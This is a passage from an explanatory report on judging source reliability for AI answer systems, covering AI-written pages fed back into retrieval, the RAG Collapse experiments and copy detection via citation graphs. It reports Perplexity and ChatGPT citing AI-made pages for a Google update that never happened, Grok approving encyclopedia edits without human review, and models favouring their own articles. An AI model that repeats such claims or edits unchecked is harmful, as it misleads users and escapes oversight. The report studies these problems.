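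Hwang and colleagues also applied their reliability estimates to three real sources. They turned claims by two politicians and a news account on X into yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered them from Google News results:

| Source | Claims | Estimated share true | Share true according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
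| News account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but the search results may have included published fact-checks of the same claims, which would make the task easier. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that selects statements that need verification. A track record describes only the kinds of claims that somebody chose to check, so 16.5% isn't the share of all Politician A's statements that are true.

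In a smaller trial, Liu and colleagues added source ratings to ConflictScore, their method of labelling each document as supporting or contradicting a claim. On TruthfulQA, one open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 82.60% with ordinary retrieval and 85.03% when it revised its answers after seeing which documents conflicted. The score rose to 85.19% when a model first assessed how trustworthy the documents were. The source ratings therefore added fewer than two correct answers per thousand questions, and nearly all of the improvement came from pointing out the conflicts. The trial relied on a model's judgement of the sources, which can be biased, and it doesn't show how much measured track records would add.

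### The well-placed individual

A common objection to ratings like these is that they favour institutions. Suppose a retired engineer who worked on the bridge writes on a forum that it opened in 1934, while a government tourism page gives 1931. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, his post gets 0.40 and the tourism page gets 0.90, even though he was there and the page's writer probably wasn't.

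The objection holds for fixed lists of source types, and updating the weights doesn't necessarily help. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon updated the weights over ten questions, using the correct relevance labels as feedback, blogs and user posts never reached the top five results, so their weights never changed. A source that starts with too low a weight may never build a record. Reserving a few places in the results for unrated sources would give them a chance to do so.

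A source's record on a particular topic is a better guide. Dong and colleagues could treat each kind of fact on a website as a separate source, so a site might have one accuracy score for dates of birth and another for places. A hobbyist's site about bridges can then outrank a ministry on opening dates, even if the ministry is more accurate on most other subjects. The 65 trustworthy sites with low PageRank suggest that many accurate sources are not prominent.

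Narrow records, however, are short. In Google's data, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five facts. Dong and colleagues merged sources with few facts into related ones, first across pages on the same site that state the same kind of fact and then across the whole site. But if the engineer has written only one post about bridges, merging it with the rest of the forum would bring back the problem.

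For a single post, the reviewer has to examine the content. If the engineer attached a photograph of the dated plaque from the opening, a reviewer could check it without knowing anything about him. A bare statement that he worked on the bridge is weaker, because anyone can make it. Content also matters when the well-known sources are wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first chose the correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but then switched its answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing it was illegal too.

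### When ratings disagree or go out of date

Two ratings of the same source often disagree because they measure different things. Some gossip sites, for example, scored high on PageRank but low on accuracy. Averaging the two scores was unnecessary because only accuracy bears on whether a claim is true.

When a source's record conflicts with the rating given to its type, the record should gradually outweigh that rating. For example, a system might start each government site with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, which gives a reliability estimate of 0.90. If one site then gets only 4 of 10 checked bridge dates right, its estimate falls to 13/20, or 0.65.

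It's also worth checking whether the disagreement affects the answer. Suppose that site gives 1934 and one other page, with a reliability of 0.70, gives 1931. The 1934 date wins by 2.20 to 0.85 if the site is rated 0.90, but loses by 0.62 to 0.85 if it is rated 0.65. When the choice of rating decides the result, the system should open the pages and look for better evidence, or report the date as uncertain. If 1934 won with either rating, the system could resolve the disagreement later.

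Ratings also go out of date as publishers change owners, editors and methods. Hwang and colleagues note that their estimates need periodic updates and that even a reliable source can suddenly publish a lot of false information, for instance after someone hacks its account. They also warn that there are few other sources to check against on specialist topics, so those ratings are harder to make and renew.

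One simple approach is to give old checks less weight. If the 18 successes and 2 failures from the earlier example are several years old, a system could count each as half a check. The estimate would fall from 0.86 to 10/12, or 0.83, and become less certain, so new checks would change it faster. This works when a source declines slowly, but not when its account is hacked. In that case, the system should set the old rating aside as soon as several new claims turn out to be false.

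The rating also has to match the document's date. A newspaper's accuracy today indicates little about a report it printed in 1934, and a page written before its publisher changed owners should keep the publisher's rating from that time. The claim record already includes the publication date and should also include the date of the rating.

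## How models come to cite one another

Rating a page by its publisher's record assumes that the publisher learned the claim from a source other than a language model. That assumption is getting weaker, because language models now write a large share of new web pages, and other models retrieve and cite those pages. A few websites can repeat one model's error, which then appears well sourced when a second model retrieves it. This support is circular because it leads back to an earlier model's output and not to anyone who observed the fact.

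### A Google update that never happened

In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray, a consultant on search engine optimisation (SEO, or getting websites to rank well in search results), recalls asking the answer engine Perplexity for recent news about her field in September 2025. The answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that Google had supposedly just released. A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks pages. Ray knew at once that the news was false, because Google hadn't named its core updates in years and she would have received many emails about a real one. Perplexity cited two pages for the claim. In a post on X on 26 September, quoted by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, Ray complained that both were AI-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs.

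Ray's explanation, which she calls a working theory, has roughly these steps:

1. A model writes an article for a website and makes up a detail, in this case the update.
2. The website publishes the article with little or no human checking.
3. Other websites run software that collects articles on a topic and has a model rewrite them. They publish the same detail in different words.
4. Somebody asks an answer engine about the topic. It retrieves several of these pages and reports the detail with several citations.
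5. The published pages become material for further articles, which later searches can find.

Ray saw the pages and the answer that cited them, but she doesn't establish which page came first or whether one agency copied the other. The two agencies might also have separately received the same fabrication from the same model. The difference hardly matters for a reviewing system, because the two pages would have a common origin either way.

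In April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews were still repeating the pages' claim that the update was real and explaining how it had supposedly changed search rankings. When Ray pressed one model further, its answer seemed to indicate that no such update existed.

Rewriting a claim can change it as well as spread it. When Something Inc. retold the story on its marketing blog, it wrongly said that Ray had invented the September update and planted it as an experiment. She did plant a fictitious update, but it was a different one, in January 2026. The blog merged the two events, and a model that retrieves the page could now repeat the error.

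The same thing could have happened with the bridge date. If the document that A, B and C's pages drew on was a travel article in which a model had guessed the year 1931, the pages would still pass every check in the claim record except the last.

### Retrieval and retraining

Developers have worried for longer about a different process called model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original training data. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, explain it with a die. A fair die rolled ten times has about a 16% chance of never showing a two. If that happens and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a two again. Each round of training likewise uses a limited sample of the previous model's output, so rare answers drop out.

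Model collapse requires someone to train a new model, whereas the loop that Ray describes leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It needs only a search tool that finds the page, so it can happen very quickly. Google's AI Overviews repeated the update that Ray planted in January less than 24 hours after she published it. The loop is also easier to interrupt, at least in principle, because removing the page removes the evidence, although Ray found that other sites had already picked hers up.

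Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* also distinguishes citing AI-written text from training on it, but the two can combine. If a developer's next training set includes the blog posts about the September update, a later model could state the false news without retrieving anything. The claim record would then give the origin as "memory", and nobody could inspect the pages behind it. Ray believes the posts have already entered training data but offers no evidence.

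### Grokipedia

Grokipedia's pages are easier to count than most AI-written pages because they are openly identified as AI-written. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in late October 2025, and its model Grok writes the entries. People can request changes but can't edit the text directly. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, Grok supplied more than three-quarters of the suggested edits and approved edits without human involvement.

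In January 2026 the Guardian tested whether ChatGPT used the encyclopedia Grokipedia as a source. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, one subject was the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and another was Richard Evans, a British historian who testified as an expert in the Holocaust denier David Irving's libel trial. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about media bias against Donald Trump. Perhaps the model relies on Grokipedia mainly where other material is scarcer, but a dozen or so questions chosen by journalists can't establish that or a general citation rate.

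OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and applies safety filters to reduce the risk of showing links associated with severe harms. This doesn't address the problem, because a filter for harmful links would let through an ordinary encyclopedia entry with a wrong date, whether a person or a model wrote it.

In a much larger count, the search-marketing software company Ahrefs found that Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*, which draws on a report by The Verge. ChatGPT cited the English-language Wikipedia about 2.9 million times in the same sample, roughly eleven times as often. The Grokipedia citations were spread over some 95,000 entries, according to beSpacific's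 *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), another count published by Ahrefs in March 2026, reports 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. These totals cover several assistants, including Google's, so they can't be compared with the earlier ChatGPT figures to tell whether use of Grokipedia rose or fell. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia, but an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search. Relative to search visits, AI assistants therefore cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

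Grokipedia's search traffic later fell by more than 80% in under two months, to below 210,000 visits a month by April 2026, according to Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*. Models may have kept citing it despite the drop. The encyclopedia has kept growing. Ahrefs counted about 738,000 pages for its March comparison, and Lawfare later found 5.9 million in the site's own list.

Law compared 10,000 pairs of entries on the same subject, one from each encyclopedia. Software scored each pair's similarity in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average was 0.79 for matching entries and about 0.62 for mismatched ones. Other web pages that rank for the same search terms scored only about 0.61, so a shared topic probably doesn't explain all of the resemblance. Wikipedia is a major source of training text for most language models, and a fact that appears in both encyclopedias may well have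 a single origin, even though a model that cites both would appear to have consulted two reference works.

Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, it may have drawn on worse sources. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations go to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have barred or deprecated, twice the share on English Wikipedia. So a Grokipedia entry's sources need checking when it disagrees with Wikipedia, and an entry that agrees may add no evidence.

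### How much of what models cite is AI-written

Druck and Smith used GPTZero's AI-text detector to check the pages ChatGPT cited in answering several hundred questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The shares were higher for questions that asked ChatGPT to compare products, places or people (45.8% in June) than for other questions (27.5%). These figures describe only the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions, many of which asked about the "best" of something, not the web as a whole.

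A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some AI-written pages, and it flags some human ones. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If the true share of AI-written pages is s, the detector reports

0.90s + 0.05(1 − s)

A reported 38.9% would then mean a true share of about 39.9%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the detector wrongly flagged 15% of human pages instead, the true share would be 31.9%. The error rates matter even more when AI-written pages are rare. If the true share were 5%, a detector with the first pair of error rates would flag about 9% of all pages, and humans would have written more than half of those.

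Druck and Smith's 95% interval for January, 38.0% to 39.9%, accounts for sampling error but not for GPTZero's errors. They also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed" as AI-written, and these include text that a person and a model produced together. The rise between January and June is somewhat more reliable than either month's figure, provided the detector's error rates stayed the same.

### What happens when a model reads its own articles

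*RAG Collapse* mainly reports an experiment on how such pages affect a model's answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual term for answering with retrieved documents.) Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, a marketing firm, and marketers have an interest in how much one page can change an AI answer. They have published their raw data, so others can check the results.

They began with 1,019 questions and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from its current set of pages. The same model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the answer, and these articles became available in the next round. The team ran three versions:

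- In *Replace All*, ten new articles replaced the entire set of pages after each round, for ten rounds.
- In *Replace One*, one article replaced one original page in each round, for twenty rounds.
- In *Search*, new articles joined the original pages in a pool, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages, for up to thirty rounds.

A run counted as collapsed when the ten answers had become essentially the same. For comparison questions, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", all ten answers had to list exactly the same names. For open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, GPT-5.2 had to find that the two answers in each of ten pairs said the same thing.

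Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 ended in collapse, or 79.6%. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed at the start, before the model saw any of its own articles, and at the end:

| Version | Model | Comparison questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 30% to 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 21% to 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% to 80% | 7% to 69% |
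| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% to 92% | 11% to 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% to 77% | 32% to 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% to 74% | 8% to 83% |

The answers didn't collapse when the team added no self-written articles. A single self-written article often had a large effect. After the first replacement, 23% of the comparison questions in *Replace One* had collapsed, compared with 29% when the model read only its own articles.

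Chance partly determined which answers survived. Asked for the best Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the original answers was now in every list, while another who had appeared often was gone. Nine repetitions of the experiment on this question ended with different sets of streamers. Even names that every answer had included at the start dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. A reviewing system that asked the same model ten times at the end of such a run would find perfect agreement, but that agreement would be almost no evidence of which streamers are best.

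The simulations make several assumptions that favour collapse. In the two *Replace* versions, the model always reads its own articles. Even in *Search*, nobody else publishes anything new, whereas on the real web fresh human writing would compete with the model's articles. Every article also answers the exact question the model will face next. To save money, the team stopped the larger *Search* runs once the compared answers had matched for four rounds, so a run that might later have diverged again could count as collapsed. Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that the process is already happening in commercial systems.

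The choice of questions matters even more for a reviewing system. About three-quarters of the runs used comparison questions. The team left out factual questions like the bridge question because they have one correct answer, and responses ought to agree on it. The study therefore measures how much variety is lost, but not how errors spread.

It also tests only whether a model follows its own earlier text, not another model's. Druck and Smith mention a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models shared one retrieval database and became more alike over time. This suggests the effect can spread between models, but how strongly it does so in current systems is still unknown.

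### Do models prefer their own text?

One page in ten could hardly have had so much influence if the model had treated all its sources alike. In the second round of *Replace One*, models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time. (This figure matches the January share of AI-written pages by coincidence.) They cited original pages 9.4% of the time when the detector classed them as AI-written and 7.4% of the time when it classed them as human-written. Whether a model had written a page itself therefore affected citation much more than whether the page was AI-written.

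The quality of the articles did not fully explain why models cited their own more often. GPT-5.2 rated every page on eight qualities, and the self-written articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question, but the two groups tied on accuracy. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, models cited 38.2% of their own and 13.3% of the others. A regression that adjusted for all eight ratings put the effect of self-authorship at 26 percentage points, with an interval of 23 to 29.

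Druck and Smith take this as a sign of self-preference, which other researchers had already found when models grade texts. The cause is less certain. A model might favour an article because it is written in the model's own style, or because it contains the answer the model would have given anyway. The team proposes to test this with an article in the model's style that gives a different answer.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no preference for citing model-written papers. They had eight models write short papers that cited others, and added each round's output to the collection from which the next round drew. After eleven rounds of additions, the models cited the real papers 63% of the times they saw one, up from 33% at the start. The models cited the model-written papers 27% to 34% of the time, roughly what random choice would produce.

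The two results don't have to conflict. In *RAG Collapse*, the model's article directly answered the question, while here the model-written papers were general pieces on the same field that competed with real research. If this difference explains the results, a model's own text has the most influence when somebody asks the question it was written to answer, as happens when a site publishes a chatbot's reply as an article.

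Model-written papers crowded out real ones despite a preference for real papers. By the final round, model-written papers outnumbered real ones by about eleven to one, and the real papers' share of all citations had fallen from 100% to 15.6%.

### Errors that return in cautious language

Yi Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, followed false claims from one article to the next, which neither of the other studies did. Liu used twelve facts and four models (versions of GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), and made a false version of each fact by changing one detail. For example, Liu changed the location of a NASA briefing from Washington to Houston.

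Two writers, both running on the same model, each produced a short article in every round, for five rounds. Each had twelve pieces of input, of which six gave the false version, two gave the true one and two were background. The remaining two places were the experiment. From the third round on, one group of writers found their own previous articles there, while the other group found outside texts of the same length. Liu kept the false version three times as common as the true one in the outside texts. The last round produced 96 articles in each group:

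| Articles in the last round | Outside texts only | Own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopt the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Returning the articles raised the share that contained the false claim by 7.3 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 13.5. It also appeared to lower the share that endorsed the claim by 8.3 points, but with an interval of −22.9 to 6.3, the fall could be chance. Of the 92 articles with the false claim, at least 60 neither endorsed nor rejected it. A typical one reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston", which still passes the wrong city to the next writer.

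This kind of sentence can mislead a support check. If the claim is that the briefing took place in Houston, a lenient judge may accept the page as support because the words match. A claim record should therefore distinguish a page that states something from one that reports what others have said.

The loop had a small effect here. Even when no articles were fed back, 85 of 96 contained the false claim because it was already common in Liu's inputs. Feeding articles back added seven cases, six of them from one model, Kimi. The test used only twelve facts, so another selection might give a different result.

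A second experiment suggests why such errors are hard to remove. Liu deleted the false detail from earlier articles where possible, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", and left everything else unchanged. Across two trials, the next writers produced the false claim without rejecting it in 71 of 96 articles when the detail was still there, and in 72 of 96 when it was gone. They took it from other inputs that still mentioned Houston, so correcting one page in a loop does little if the copies stay online.

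### Choosing the same sources without copying

Models can also cite the same sources when no page has copied another. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this in the first stage of their study, before adding any model-written papers. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 120 real papers about distillation. For each of 120 writing tasks, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the team invented author names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts so that a paper's fame couldn't directly influence the choice.

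The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it had been shown each of them about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, and those from different companies agreed nearly as well as those from the same one. A single shared pattern accounted for about 70% of the differences in how often the models cited each paper. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work.

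Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their combined choices looked random. The top twelve papers received 18.9% of their citations, against the 18.7% expected for that smaller set if choices were random. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. When the team reworded all the titles and abstracts, GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed, so it was responding to the content and not to familiar phrases, though it might still have recognised some papers from their content.

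Using several models didn't remove much of the concentration. An equal mix of all eleven kept 72% of the average model's excess concentration over random choice, and the best mix the team could find kept about 55%. Using the least concentrated model alone kept 60%.

*Scoring With the Engine*, described earlier, seems to show the opposite, because different answer engines rarely cited the same address. The results probably differ because those engines searched the web separately and so chose from different lists, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues gave every model candidates from one collection. When the models in a reviewing system share a search tool, we should therefore expect matching citations, and these are poor evidence that the cited page is the best one. The study covers one academic topic, so the strength of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

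### When the AI-written page is right

Much AI-written text is correct, so a reviewer who dismissed all of it would lose good information. Ray herself cites a New York Times test in which Google's AI Overviews were right 91% of the time. A citation loop makes the sources dependent on one another, but the claim they share may still be true.

Suppose three pages give the same year for a bridge, each page is right 91% of the time, and only two years are possible. If the pages are independent, the odds in favour of their year are about 1,000 to 1. If two of them are rewrites of the third, the odds are about 10 to 1. The year is probably right in both cases, but a reviewing system that counts the rewrites as independent sources will report a probability of 99.9% when the correct figure is 91%. About one in eleven such claims will be wrong, rather than the one in a thousand implied by the reported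 probability.

Human copying has the same effect, so whether a person or a model wrote a page is a poor guide to its independence. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the year and puts it in a carefully written article has added no evidence, and no detector would flag the article. A model might write a page from council minutes that nobody had put online before, and that page would be new evidence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave AI-generated sources a fixed weight of 0.30, which would penalise the page based on the minutes but not the journalist's article. A rewrite can also add evidence if whoever produces it checks the year against another record.

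The system therefore has to trace the claim on each page back to its source. If all three pages behind A, B and C lead to one model's unsourced answer, the date deserves no more weight than that answer alone. And if the answer came from an earlier version of model A, then A's citation of the page shows only that two versions of A agree.

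## Tracing support back to its origin

A reviewing system can trace a claim to its origin by following the references on the pages that make it. If the pages don't name their sources, the system can look for shared mistakes, which suggest copying.

### Drawing a citation graph

A citation graph is a diagram with a point for every claim and document, and an arrow from each point to whatever it took the claim from. The claim record supplies the first arrows, and the system builds the rest:

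1. For each page that supports the claim, find out where its author got this particular fact and draw an arrow there. A page may list forty references, but the date probably came from one or two of them.
2. Repeat this for each new page until the trail reaches somebody who observed, measured or officially recorded the fact. That document is an origin.
3. Merge reposts and near-copies into one point.
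4. Mark any loops, where the arrows lead back to a page already on the trail.
5. Count the origins behind each answer, not the pages.

Here is what a reviewer might find for the bridge, with details as imaginary as before:

| Document | Where it got the date | How the reviewer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Travel site (cited by A) | 2012 tourist brochure | Nearly identical paragraph, no credit |
| Blog (cited by B) | 2012 tourist brochure | The blog names it |
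| Hotel website (cited by C) | The blog | The website links to it |
| 2012 tourist brochure | Unknown | It names no source |
| 1934 newspaper (cited by D) | The reporter's own observation | The report describes the ceremony |
| Local history site (cited by E) | Unknown | It names no source |

All three votes for 1931 trace back to the brochure. The votes for 1934 trace back to the newspaper and perhaps to a second origin, depending on where the local history site got its date.

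A program can find near-copies by comparing short runs of words. One common measure divides the number of word pairs that appear in both texts by the number of different word pairs across the two. "The bridge opened to traffic in 1931" and "The bridge was opened to traffic in 1931" share five of eight pairs, or 63%. "Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1931" shares only two of ten with the first sentence, although it could easily be a rewrite of that sentence.

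The grading rules in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* list other signs of a common root, such as identical quotations, identical specific figures, or a credit to the same news agency. Under these rules, a page that merely summarises what "multiple outlets report" counts under whatever it summarises. An analysis that adds its own verification to an original report counts separately, but a paraphrase doesn't.

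Even when an answer is correct, the pages it cites often share a root. The same paper audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had already passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited pages went back to a single root.

The graph should also include anything the models share. Kawada and Kellis warn that three agents that rely on the same model family, document collection, search tool or intermediate text may provide much less information than three independent agents would. If A and B both read a summary that one tool wrote, the graph should include that summary as a point that both answers depend on.

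A loop appears when page X credits page Y for the date and page Y credits page X. They can't both have taken it from each other, so one of them must have had the date before it added the reference. Archived copies may show which page gave the date first and whether it cited another source at the time. If no page in the loop cites a source outside it for the date, all the pages together count as one unsourced statement.

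### When the trail ends without a source

Many trails end like the brochure's, at a page that states a date without explaining how its author knew it. The page may still be right, so the system shouldn't discard it, but it also shouldn't automatically count it as a separate origin.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a memory for long-running AI agents in which each stored claim keeps links to the material it came from. It uses a strict rule under which two claims count as independent only if each has at least one accepted origin and they have no origin in common. The memory explicitly marks missing sources as "unavailable", so a claim that leads only to missing sources can't count as independent.

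This rule can be too cautious. Suppose one page takes the date from council minutes and the newspaper, while another takes it from the newspaper and a plaque. The pages fail the test because they share the newspaper, even though together they have three origins. Counting the origins directly avoids this problem.

When some origins are unknown, a system can calculate the result twice, first treating each unknown origin as separate and then merging it with the other origins that support the same answer. If the same answer wins both times, further tracing is unlikely to change the result. If the winner changes, it's worth having a person look for the missing source. If nobody can find it, the system should report the date as uncertain.

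### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

A graph can't show copying that leaves no credit or recognisable wording. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) estimates the probability of copying from the values that sources give. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to how teachers check for cheating in a multiple-choice quiz. They look for shared wrong answers, because two pupils with the same right answers may both have studied.

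Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time when it works independently, every question has 100 equally likely false values, and a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source. For any one question, the probabilities are:

| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
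| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | × 0.2 |

Two independent sources give the same false value with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.0004. If one copies the other, they share a false value whenever the copied value is wrong. This has probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, plus a tiny chance of coincidence. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0004 gives the factor of 400.

If the odds of copying start at 1 to 4, a single shared false value raises them to 100 to 1. About 33 shared true values would have the same effect, and each disagreement cancels the effect of about nine shared true values. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which two sources agree on three correct values and differ on two others. The probability that they are independent rises from 50% to 92%.

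The table doesn't show which source copied the other, but differences in accuracy can help identify the copier. Suppose a hobbyist's site gives the correct date for 95% of the bridges that only it covers, but for only 60% of those it shares with another site. By the reasoning of Berti-Equille and colleagues, the hobbyist probably copied the shared dates. The direction of copying matters when the sources differ in reliability, because the system should keep the original's vote and discount the copier's.

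### Estimating truth, accuracy and copying together

The copying test requires knowing which shared values are false, and a system that knew this wouldn't need the test. Dong and colleagues therefore use a truth-discovery loop like the ones described earlier, but each round also takes copying into account:

1. For every pair of sources, calculate the probability of copying, using the current estimates of which values are true. In the first round there are none, so allow for each shared value being either true or false.
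2. Recount the votes for each value, with less weight for votes that are probably copied.
3. Update each source's accuracy from the result, and start the next round.

The loop ends when the accuracies settle or the chosen values start to switch back and forth.

A copier keeps part of its vote, because it may have found some values itself. The system takes the sources that give the same value one at a time. Each source keeps this share of its vote:

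(1 − c × P₁) × (1 − c × P₂) × …

Here c is the chance that a copier copied a particular value, 0.8 in the example. Each source already counted contributes one factor, in which P is the probability of copying between that source and the new one. If each pair among three sources has a 40% probability of copying, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14. An exact calculation over every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08. If copying is certain for every pair, the votes count as 1, 0.2 and 0.04, for a total of 1.24.

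Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that list where five researchers work. Source 1 is right about everyone. Source 3 is wrong about three people, and sources 4 and 5 copy it, so a plain vote gets all three wrong. The scores for two of them, Carey and Halevy, change as follows:

| | Carey: UCI (right) | Carey: AT&T | Carey: BEA | Halevy: Google (right) | Halevy: UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
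| Plain votes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Copying discounted, round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Copying discounted, round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.85 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy also included, final round | 4.73 | 2.08 | 1.47 | 6.67 | 1.47 |

In the first round the method also suspects sources 1 and 2 of copying, with a probability of 0.87, because they agree on three people. The recount indicates that those shared values are true, so in the second round the probability drops to 0.18. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share false values and remain under suspicion. Carey's affiliation comes out right only after the method includes accuracy, which gives source 1 enough weight to win alone. (The last row adds up log-odds weights, so it isn't comparable with the vote counts above it.)

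The method must discount copying from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copiers wins the early votes, as the reference site did in the Dawid–Skene example. The copying then becomes hard to detect because the shared mistakes are treated as true. In simulations by Dong and colleagues in which 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote.

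They also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote got 71 of the 100 right. Weighting by accuracy got 79, discounting copies got 83, and doing both got 87. Also treating similar lists as partial support for one another brought the total to 89. The most-copied stores weren't especially reliable. A vote among the ten stores that each probably had more than ten copiers got only 58% right.

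These gains may not carry over to other data. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) compared 12 methods, including this one, and found that none was consistently the most accurate. The results depended on the data and the user's parameter settings.

### Do shared errors prove that a model copied?

Language models don't fit the assumption of 100 equally likely false values. If q is the chance that two wrong sources give the same value and e is the error rate, a shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by

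c / (e × q) + (1 − c)

With q at 1%, this gives the factor of 400. Dong and colleagues allow for uneven errors by using a realistic rate of coincidence, which can be very high for models. At the 87% that Manrique and colleagues measured on Colombian law, the factor is only 4.8. Part of the drop comes from having fewer options, since three equally likely wrong options would already reduce the factor to about 12.

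Even 4.8 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the models err independently. Without copying, two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent, but on 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, a shared false value would multiply the odds of copying by only 1.7.

Shared errors are good evidence that models are dependent, but they seldom prove that one copied another, since shared training text or a tempting wrong option can also cause them. The distinction often matters little for weighting votes, but it matters for tracing, because a reviewer who wrongly concludes that one model copied another may stop looking for the document both answers came from.

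Unusual mistakes that two sources share are much better evidence of a common origin. Suppose two pages both give 1931 and misspell the engineer's name in the same odd way. If only one in a hundred independent mistakes would produce that spelling, the factor is back at 400. A reviewer should therefore compare the details around a claim as well as the claim.

### The bridge, counted by origin

The five votes for the bridge can now be weighted by origin. The table gives the probability of 1934 under different assumptions, using the same invented reliabilities as before:

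| | D and E have separate origins | D and E share an origin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C have separate origins | 57% | 31% |
| A, B and C share an origin | 88% | 71% |

Counting A, B and C as one source raises the probability of 1934 from 57% to about 88%, the same result as the earlier grouping. If the local history site took its date from the newspaper, D and E also share an origin, and the system should count only D, the more reliable model. The odds for 1934 are then 0.85 / 0.15 divided by 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.43 to 1, which is about 71%. The correct year is more likely in both cases, so the system could accept it without finding out where the site got its date.

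A reviewer who traced only the sources for 1934 could end up at 31% and choose the wrong year, because duplicates among the sources for other years would still be counted. The system should therefore trace the support for every serious candidate before it recounts.

The calculation is simplified because it treats models with a shared origin as perfect copies. Under the discount of Dong and colleagues, A, B and C would together count as 1.24 votes, and the probability of 1934 would be 86% instead of 88%. The calculation also uses each model's general reliability rather than that of the document behind its answer. If the reviewer considered the brochure no better than a coin toss between the two years, its weight would be zero, and D's vote alone would give 1934 a probability of 85%.

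When several models read the same document, their agreement is evidence of what the document says. If A, B and C all report the brochure's date as 1931, it's unlikely that they all misread it, so we can be more confident that the brochure gives 1931, though the brochure itself could still be wrong.

### Where copying stays hidden

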